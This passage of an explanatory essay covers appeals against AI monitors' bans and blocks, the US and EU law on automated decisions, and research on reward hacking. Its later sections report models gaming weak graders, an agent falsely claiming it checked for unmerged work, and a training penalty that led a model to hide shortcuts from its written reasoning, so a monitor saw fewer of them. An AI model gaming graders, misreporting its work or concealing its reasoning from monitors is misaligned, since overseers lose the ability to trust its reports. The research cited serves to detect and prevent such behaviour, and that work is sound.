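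An appeal should therefore have to add something that a dishonest user would find hard to fake, such as a document that a third party confirms or a pointer to a message in the record that the monitor overlooked. An argument that the rule doesn't cover the conduct should also count, since the reviewer can test it against the text of the rule. Repeating the request should not trigger another review. If a reviewer reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, someone who can ask ten times has a 40% chance of winning at least once.

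An appellant who can't produce evidence may still be innocent. In the example, 40% of wrongly banned testers have no contract to show. A missing contract lowers the probability that the ban was wrong from 5% to about 2%, which is a reason to ask for other evidence rather than close the case.

### Letting two AI systems argue the case

Debate is another way to help a weak reviewer. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a judge decides. In an appeal, one system could defend the ban and the other could argue for the user.

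In Carro and colleagues' experiments with people, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about topics such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 58%. Questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one side did not help (51% before and 49% after). Taking a vote among several people who had read the debate raised accuracy further, from 43% to 63%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

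These gains are real, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When no beliefs were planted, the AI judge GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score, an average of its accuracy on correct solutions and on incorrect ones, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without improvement, judges checked less once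 a critic was present. The judge gpt-oss-20B, for example, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a program could verify every answer in these tasks, but it can't verify a user's intentions. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and further rounds of rebuttal changed almost no verdicts, which is probably true of appeals too. A company could therefore ask one independent model for its best objection to the ban and have the reviewer check that objection against the record, without further rounds of rebuttal.

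Elasky and colleagues also point out that, in earlier experiments, debate helped more when the debaters could quote a text the judge could not see, and less when the judge had the text too. Part of debate's value thus comes from the evidence it brings in, which again favours an appeal with a contract attached over one with a better argument.

### What people regard as fair

Appeals are useful for more than accuracy, because people also care how a company treats them. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a loan decision by an algorithm and varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and being able to contest the result made them rate the procedure as fairer. The study found no evidence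 that human oversight affected either rating.

People still care who hears their appeal. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Someone may want a human to read her own case even if she gains little comfort from having a human supervise the system in general.

An appeal form alone may achieve nothing. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation, and none made the decisions seem fairer to participants than having no appeal did. Many participants used the appeal to object to automated moderation itself, which reviewing an individual decision could not address. The loan study and the moderation study differ in too many ways for us to tell why their results conflict. Both measure people's impressions,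 which a company could improve with a polite process that never reverses a decision.

### Rerunning verdicts and challenging patterns

An outside auditor can check the tester's ban by adding the contract to the inputs and rerunning the monitor. To do that, she needs the evidence record, access to the version of the monitor that made the decision, and saved copies of anything it looked up. The company therefore has to keep old versions running until the appeal deadline passes, or arrange for the firm that rents it the model to do so.

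Some complaints are about a pattern, such as a monitor treating one language or profession worse than others. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 such disputes about hate speech to Appeals Centre Europe, which disagreed with the platforms in 68% of them. The rate was 84% for digiQ, a Slovak group whose cases were mostly in Slovak. This is good evidence that platforms leave up a lot of hateful content in Slovak. But because the groups chose the posts, it doesn't show what share of such posts the platforms miss or whether they do worse in Slovak than in English.

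To show that, an auditor needs random samples of bans in both languages. If she reviews 300 in each and finds six wrong bans in English and 27 in Slovak, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 times.

Even then, the monitor may be no more likely to ban an innocent Slovak speaker than any other innocent user. Suppose two groups each have 100,000 users, and the monitor catches every misuser and wrongly bans 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100 people per group. If one group contains 1,000 misusers and the other 100, about 9% of the bans are wrong in the first group and 50% in the second. The auditor therefore also needs to know how many innocent accounts the monitor left alone. She can then test directly whether language affects the verdicts by translating the same sessions into the other language and rerunning the monitor on both versions.

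Appeals Centre Europe decides individual disputes and doesn't comment on general policy in its decisions, so the groups have to identify patterns across cases themselves and take them to regulators. As far as the Centre knows, the platforms have carried out only a handful of its decisions in the three groups' cases. When an auditor proves a pattern, the remedy should cover everyone the faulty rule affected, because at Anthropic's rate of appeal, correcting only the bans that people appealed would leave about 96% of bans untouched.

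## What the law requires

An AI company that bans a user mostly decides what appeal to offer. US lenders have had less choice since the 1970s, when Congress required them to give reasons for refusing credit. Congress also required credit bureaus to recheck disputed data. Much of the later law on automated decisions imposes similar duties.

### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give her its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she missed the required score isn't enough under Regulation B, which implements the act.

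Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a report from a credit bureau (a company that collects people's payment records) must name the bureau. The applicant can then see her file and dispute anything in it. The bureau normally has 30 days to reinvestigate, and it must correct or delete any entry that it finds wrong or can't verify.

Lenders usually give their reasons as standard phrases called reason codes, such as "too many recent applications for credit". The official commentary on Regulation B describes one acceptable way to choose them. For each factor *k*, the lender takes the applicant's points, *s*ₖ, and the average points of applicants who only just passed, *m*ₖ, and calculates

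shortfall = *m*ₖ − *s*ₖ

The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 155.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 62 | 22 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 25 | 45 | 20 |
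| Age of oldest account | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Total | 115 | 158 | |

The lender would cite her payment history and her use of credit. She wouldn't see the points, the averages or the pass mark, so the formula would stay secret. But neither reason has to be one that would change the decision if she fixed it. Raising her payment history to the average would bring her score only to 137, and she would still be refused. The commentary also doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. Reason codes are more useful for deciding which data to check than for working out what would reverse the decision.

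Checking the data is often worthwhile. For a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, helped 1,001 people review their credit reports. About 26% found an error that might affect their score. Roughly four in five of those who filed a dispute had a report changed in some way, and 13% of all participants saw their score change. About 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have qualified them for a cheaper loan.

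A dispute can change a report without fully correcting it, though. When the Commission followed up in 2015 with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes, 84 still believed that at least one entry was wrong. The participants also had expert help, so people disputing alone may do worse. According to a 2012 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the credit bureaus passed about 85% of disputes on to the companies that had supplied the data. Those companies then often check their own records, which is weak review for the same reason that rerunning the same monitor is.

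### The Houston teachers' scores

Credit law lets people dispute the data behind a score but not the formula. In 2017, a federal court in Texas considered scores that teachers couldn't check at all. The Houston school district rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much each had raised pupils' test results, and it used the ratings in decisions about dismissal. SAS, the private company that owned the model, kept its workings secret. The teachers' union sued, and its expert got limited access to the code but couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but wouldn't promptly correct one, because rerunning the model could change other teachers' scores.

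The judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim should go to trial, since they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. He did not find that any score was wrong, and he rejected their argument that the model was too irrational to use. He also didn't order SAS to reveal its code. He reasoned that if secrecy made a fair process impossible, the district should stop using the scores for such decisions, and SAS could keep its code secret. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

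An interim ruling by one trial court doesn't bind other courts. Due process restricts only government bodies, and the teachers could invoke it because they had a legal interest in keeping their jobs. The ruling could help a public employee whom an agency dismisses based on a secret monitor, but not a customer of a private AI company.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

EU law applies to private companies too. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to the data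 the company holds about her and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

Having an employee click "confirm" may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud as automated decisions because Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic.

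The article can also apply when two companies split the work. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a German credit agency that calculated scores but left lending decisions to banks. The Court held that the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise, the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked, and the agency could say it hadn't decided anything. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that rents out a monitor whose misuse scores its customers almost always follow.

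In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU decided what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit was good, but it refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

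The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also has to explain why the information it gave her pointed to a different result from the real assessment. This comes close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful, although the Court didn't say how to test for that.

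The Court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough. That is a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues found to be weak evidence that a decision is wrong. But she can also demand the data itself under Article 15 and check it for wrong entries.

The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This goes further than the Houston ruling because an independent body can examine the secret without making it public. For a monitor, the authority could read the detection rules and check the stated reasons against them, while the user receives only a summary.

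Those rights could still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that it could make automated decisions the default in employment and credit and let companies refuse access requests they considered abusive. By March 2026, a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change to Article 22 (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing articles therefore still apply in December 2026.

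### Platforms, gig workers and high-risk AI

The EU's Digital Services Act, under which Appeals Centre Europe hears disputes, regulates appeals in more detail. Any service that stores information for its users must give reasons when it suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. It must state the facts and the rule it relied on, how the user can challenge the decision, and whether it used automated tools. Online platforms, except the smallest, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and they may not decide those complaints by automated tools alone. An unsatisfied user can then go to a certified outside body such as the Centre.

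The Platform Work Directive goes furthest. It covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers, whether or not they count as employees. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. These rights also apply when software only supported the decision, so a company can't avoid them by adding a human to the process.

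Few workers can use the directive yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and only four did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists with them. Where a state hasn't written the directive into national law, a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company.

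The European Union's AI Act provides a right of explanation when a person makes the final decision. Under *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), someone can ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The listed high-risk uses include credit scoring, exam monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour.

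It's uncertain whether this right already applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list. It didn't postpone Article 86, which on a plain reading of *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. They also include the duty to keep a system's logs for at least six months, so a person might have a right to an explanation more than a year before anyone has to keep the logs needed to check it.

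### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026, the state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suit has suspended enforcement, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written six weeks later, still treats 1 January as the date for compliance.

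The Colorado law applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. According to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), an organisation that refuses someone has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language and tell the person how to request human review. The person can have wrong data corrected but, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, not opinions, predictions or scores. If a monitor wrongly gave someone a high risk score, they would have to find a false fact behind it or rely on the human reviewer.

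She can't sue under the law herself. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 he must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before acting. He has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise doesn't bind him and asks for a delay of at least 12 months after the final rules appear.

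California's rules start on the same day. They apply only to businesses above certain sizes and only when a system "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Human review exempts a decision from the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, examines it with the other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Where the rules apply, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. The rules cover fields similar to Colorado's, but not insurance or essential public services.

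### Which of these laws reach a monitor

These laws differ in how much a machine has to contribute before a person gains any rights.

| Law | Machine's part in the decision | Main limit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decides alone | Significant effect on a person | In force |
| Digital Services Act | Any or none | Hosting services, and for complaints, public platforms | In force |
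| Platform Work Directive | Decides or supports | People working through apps | Four countries met the deadline |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Output is a basis for the decision | Listed high-risk uses | In force on its wording, but disputable |
| Colorado | Materially influences | Listed fields | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| California | Substantially replaces a human | Listed fields, larger businesses | Due on 1 January 2027 |

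None of these laws gives rights to an AI agent, because an agent isn't a legal person. A blocked command matters legally only through its effect on a person. When the monitor wrongly stops the branch deletion, the user loses a minute or two, and a court is unlikely to consider that a significant effect.

The banned security tester has a much better case, at least in the EU. She can ask for her data under Article 15, which probably includes the monitor's findings about her. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a monitor's notes on someone's sessions look similar. To use Article 22, she must also show that no human was meaningfully involved in the decision to ban her and that the ban affected her significantly. Losing an account she needs for paid work should count as a significant effect, but a hobbyist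 would find this harder to show. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court accepted such an argument from a user who relied on the social network X for work, after its software restricted his account.

Her position under the Digital Services Act is less clear. An AI service that saves chats and files may count as storing information for its users, and so have to give her reasons. But only services that also spread users' content to the public have to handle complaints and engage with outside dispute bodies. A coding agent or private chatbot usually doesn't spread content this way, so she may have no right to the kind of review someone banned from Facebook gets.

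In the United States, she would mostly have to rely on her contract, and an AI company's terms usually give it wide freedom to close accounts. Access to an AI tool isn't on Colorado's or California's list of covered decisions. If her employer dismissed her because of the ban, the dismissal could be a covered decision. But her claim would be against the employer, which may know no more than she does about the basis for the monitor's verdict.

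A company whose agent is blocked can't use Articles 15 or 22 for itself, because data protection law protects human beings, though a sole trader can. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unusually, also protects business applicants. The Digital Services Act covers companies as users too, with the same limits as for the tester. A 2019 EU regulation requires online marketplaces and app stores to give business sellers reasons for a suspension and a way to complain. That could help a shop whose agent lists goods on a marketplace, but a draft of the omnibus from the Council of the EU (2026) would repeal the regulation.

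For most businesses, the contract therefore matters more than any statute. A large customer can negotiate for evidence records, response times and a named reviewer before it deploys an agent, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms.

Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to pay claims, and a monitor blocks one payment as suspected fraud. The claimant never used the AI system, but the block is a decision about her. If nobody reviews it, she can invoke Article 22 in the EU, and Colorado's law should cover her once it takes effect. Her legal claim is normally against the office. Under *SCHUFA*, she might also have one against the monitor's supplier if the office followed the monitor's output almost automatically.

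The colleague whose branch the agent deletes has a different problem, because the monitor wrongly allowed the deletion. Laws on automated decisions give rights to the person the decision is about, and nobody made a decision about him. He would need to claim compensation for the damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. But it doesn't cover the loss of data used professionally, so it could cover a family's photographs but not the colleague's code.

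### Whether the law leaves a gap

Existing law is arguably enough. Its protections depend on how a decision affects people, so a claimant who doesn't receive her benefit has the same rights whether a scoring model rejected her or a monitor stopped the agent that was paying her. Courts have also adapted older rules without new legislation, as *SCHUFA* shows. Businesses can negotiate or change supplier. A statutory appeal for every wrong block would cost far more than the retries it replaced.

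This argument is convincing for single commands, but weaker where people don't know that a monitor was involved. The claimant may hear only that her payment is "pending", because the office's agent received the block and moved on to the next case. She has a right to contest the decision, but nobody has told her that a decision was made. Colorado's notice duty helps only if the office recognises the block as an adverse decision, which it may not do if the block looks like a delay that nobody chose.

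The argument is weakest for account bans, which Anthropic alone now imposes by the million. A banned user's rights depend on where she lives and whether the service publishes its users' content, which have little to do with how badly the ban hurts her. Legislators could close most of this gap by extending two duties from the Digital Services Act to any AI account that someone pays for or needs for work. Providers would have to give specific reasons for a ban and let the user file a complaint that a human helps decide. The smallest providers could be exempt, as they already are from the platform rules on complaints.

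Credit law also requires a bureau to delete an entry it can't verify. A similar rule would suit bans, requiring a company to lift a ban if it couldn't produce the sessions behind it. The rule would give companies a reason to keep evidence until the appeal deadline, but it would also lift the bans on some real attackers when records went missing. Legislators might therefore let a company keep a ban for the most serious suspicions, such as work on biological weapons, provided an outside authority had seen the evidence before it was lost.

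## What happens when a model is trained on the criteria

A company that gives reasons for its verdicts needs written criteria and a judge that applies them. It can also use the judge's scores to train its agents through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to get a higher score, called the reward. If the judge makes mistakes or the criteria leave something out, the model can learn to raise its score without doing what the criteria are meant to ensure, which researchers call reward hacking.

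### How a model learns criteria it never sees

Most of the experiments on this problem use a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16, and a judge scores each one against a rubric, using a weighted formula like the one described earlier. Training then compares each answer's reward, *R*ᵢ, with the rest of the group:

advantage of answer *i* = (*R*ᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

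Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats over thousands of prompts.

Suppose four of 16 answers to a medical question end with advice to see a doctor, one criterion gives credit for that advice, and the answers are otherwise equally good. If the four score 0.55 and the rest score 0.50, the four have an advantage of 1.7 and the rest have −0.6. The formula divides by the spread of the scores, so when nothing else separates the answers, the size of the bonus doesn't affect the advantages. Scores of 0.90 and 0.50 would produce the same ones.

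A model can learn what a criterion rewards without being told that the criterion exists. In the main experiment on rubric training, by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model received only the question, without the rubric that the judge used, and still learned what earned credit. Hiding the text of a rubric therefore offers no protection once the score is the reward, because every score reveals a little about the criteria.

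An agent trained on the branch monitor's scores would receive the same kind of information. If it scores better when it says "I checked for unmerged work", it learns to say so whether or not it checked. This is easiest to learn for criteria that recur across many prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues give the example of "well-organized", which a model can satisfy on any prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary.

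### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regularly graded the model's answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

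To measure hacking, they looked at the credit the model had just learned to earn and asked how much of it the panel rejected:

exploitation rate at checkpoint *t* = Σ *w*ₖ*N*ₖ*J*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ*N*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*. *N*ₖ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. *J*ₖ is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. The sums cover every criterion on 300 test questions. If the model newly earns 10 points and all three judges reject criteria worth 4 of them, the rate is 40%.

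| Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% in both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, the panel judged most of the new credit to be undeserved. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. Their rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the more capable models did not exploit the weak grader any less.

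The rate is an imperfect measure of hacking because a grader that errs at random also produces new credits that the panel rejects. When genuine learning slows, those errors make up a larger share of new credits, and the rate rises even if the model is exploiting nothing. The scores are therefore important supporting evidence. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the training grader's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. A model trained with the strong grader ended at 0.316.

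Each combination of subject and grader had only one training run, and the panel consists of language models that could share blind spots with the graders. But chance variation is unlikely to explain the main result, because the weak and strong runs differed so much. Shared blind spots are also unlikely to explain it, because the outside test's results closely matched the panel's.

### Three ways to fool a grader

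Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort the undeserved credits into three groups, which were similar in size. The first consists mostly of credits for the criteria joined by "and" described earlier. The table illustrates each group using the branch case.

| The grader's mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts part of what a criterion requires | 36% | The agent should list the branches and back them up. It only lists them. |
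| It treats something unstated as stated | 35% | The agent should explain why the deletion is safe. It says "this is safe" and gives no reason. |
| It matches the topic and not the precise claim | 29% | The agent should report whether the branches hold unmerged work. It reports when somebody last changed them. |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes hardly changed between graders, between subjects or during training. The model was producing more of the answers that graders already misjudged, rather than finding new ways to mislead them. A company could therefore check a monitor for these mistakes before anyone trains on its scores.

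### When the rubric is the problem

Some problems would have remained even with a perfect grader. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader against answers from the untrained model. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

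On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric scored the trained model higher for completeness (5.6 against 4.6) but lower for factual correctness (4.0 against 4.9), conciseness (2.8 against 5.7) and overall quality (3.9 against 4.9). Its answers had nearly tripled in length. The rubrics help explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer could therefore earn more credit for what it included and lose little for errors or unwanted content.

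Even the judges without the rubric had some criteria, because their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. These instructions probably counted against long answers. No doctor compared the two sets of answers. Still, the drop in factual correctness would matter to patients whether they prefer long or short answers.

A monitor's rubric usually has the opposite gap, since it lists warning signs but doesn't describe good work. An agent trained on that score alone could score very well by never deleting anything. Adding a reward for finishing the task would correct this, but would also give the agent a reason to finish it in ways that don't show any of the warning signs.

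### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a better grader, which cut the exploitation rate to between a quarter and a half of the final rate with the weak grader. But training needs a grade for every answer, and strong graders cost more. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' experiments cost about 20 times as much as the training grader.

Another option is to stop training before the damage starts. The training grader's score is useless for this, because it was still at or near its highest point when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely the same model was to write those answers without it:

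gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)], per unit of text

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write when shown it. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of when the score did. A company could stop training when the gap stops closing.

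Yang and colleagues instead dropped a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge answers to questions from other benchmarks. When no criteria were dropped, the largest model's score on research questions peaked at 67.5% and then fell by about 22 points, and late in training all of its answers ran to the length limit. Dropping half the criteria raised its average score over the last third of training from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical questions the gain was only 2 points.

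With half the criteria dropped, the score on research questions still fell 16 points from its peak, so the method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Removing near-duplicate criteria together worked better than removing them one by one. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

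Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to catch hacking as it begins. They planted a known flaw in the reward:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

The feature was a particular word, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They tested each one on instruction-following and on health questions, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It began between steps 68 and 478, and sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. The harm could be large. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a planted flaw scored 47.4, but a model rewarded for praising itself scored 36.1.

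Wang and colleagues then gave the training logs to an AI agent that could compare early answers with late ones but could not see which flaw they had planted. The agent found the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six, because self-praise looks suspicious only when all the answers contain it. The comparison covered only runs where hacking had occurred, so it did not measure the false alarm rate.

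A company can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training a model on it. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), one model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but is seriously flawed, a second model confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses credit. For example, one rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks. After up to seven rounds, scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single pass and 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew longer.

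The attacking model had to write out the flawed answer. When it only described possible flaws, accuracy reached just 71.7%. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that corrected for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less hacking, because *Rubric Armor* doesn't measure how much undeserved credit the models earned during training. A company could test a monitor's rules in the same way. Before relying on a rule about deletions, it could ask a model to write a command that obeys the rule but still destroys a colleague's work.

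The studies agree that early training usually brings real improvement before hacking takes over. The training grader's score keeps rising after quality starts to fall, so it can't reveal the problem. Nearly all the errors that matter are cases where the grader is too generous. In Yang and colleagues' dropout experiments, the grader gave credit where the stronger judge did not on about 40% of criteria, while the reverse happened on at most about 3%. All the remedies help, but none has eliminated hacking.

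These studies also share limits. All of them trained small open models to write answers and relied mostly on other language models to judge the answers. None trained an agent against a monitor that blocks commands.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Training can also damage the evidence that a monitor reads. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

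If shortcuts rose in line with those features, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The model admitted 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, so the number it took silently rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on admissions in the reasoning would have recorded a small drop in shortcuts while missing about four times as many as before.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google gives this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

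### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can exploit a grader out of habit, without inferring that a grader exists. It might also infer what the grader rewards and aim for that. Such a model could then change its behaviour as soon as it learned something new about the grader, whereas a habit takes many rewards to build.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this by changing what a model believes. Suppose researchers teach a programming model that its grader gives higher scores to one style of loop, and the model starts using that style. It may be trying to get a higher score, or it may assume that users like the same style. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained models on invented documents in which the grader rewards one thing and the users or developers want another, then checked which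 preference the models followed.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to side with its grader in particular, not just to repeat whatever earned credit. The result comes from one run, and released models, which do get safety training, may behave differently.

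### Correcting one case and training on it

These results support distinguishing between using a verdict to correct a case and using it as a training signal. When a monitor wrongly allows a deletion, one team loses its branches. If the verdict is also used as a reward, the agent becomes more likely to act that way again.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this effect can grow. Suppose an agent is scored on the criterion "checks for unmerged work". It runs the check in 98% of attempts and falsely claims to have run it in the other 2%. The monitor gives credit for 90% of the real checks, because it overlooks some in a long log, and for 95% of the false claims, which are easy to spot. Without training on the verdicts, the false claims stay at 2% of attempts. If each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share in proportion to the credit it earns, the false claims make up 82% of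 attempts after 100 rounds, even though the monitor's accuracy on each behaviour hasn't changed.

A colleague who objects to a permitted deletion may find that the record shows "yes" for every question about precautions. If the agent was trained on those questions, the answers are weaker evidence than they look, and the colleague should ask for the output of the check itself. An evidence record should therefore state whether the agent was trained on the monitor's verdicts.

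A company that wants to train on its monitor's verdicts can keep a second monitor whose verdicts are never used in training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. The second monitor needs different criteria as well as a different model, because the panel also preferred the worse answers when it used the training rubric. The company would also have to avoid using the second monitor's scores to choose among many trained versions, because doing so would gradually make those scores a target too.

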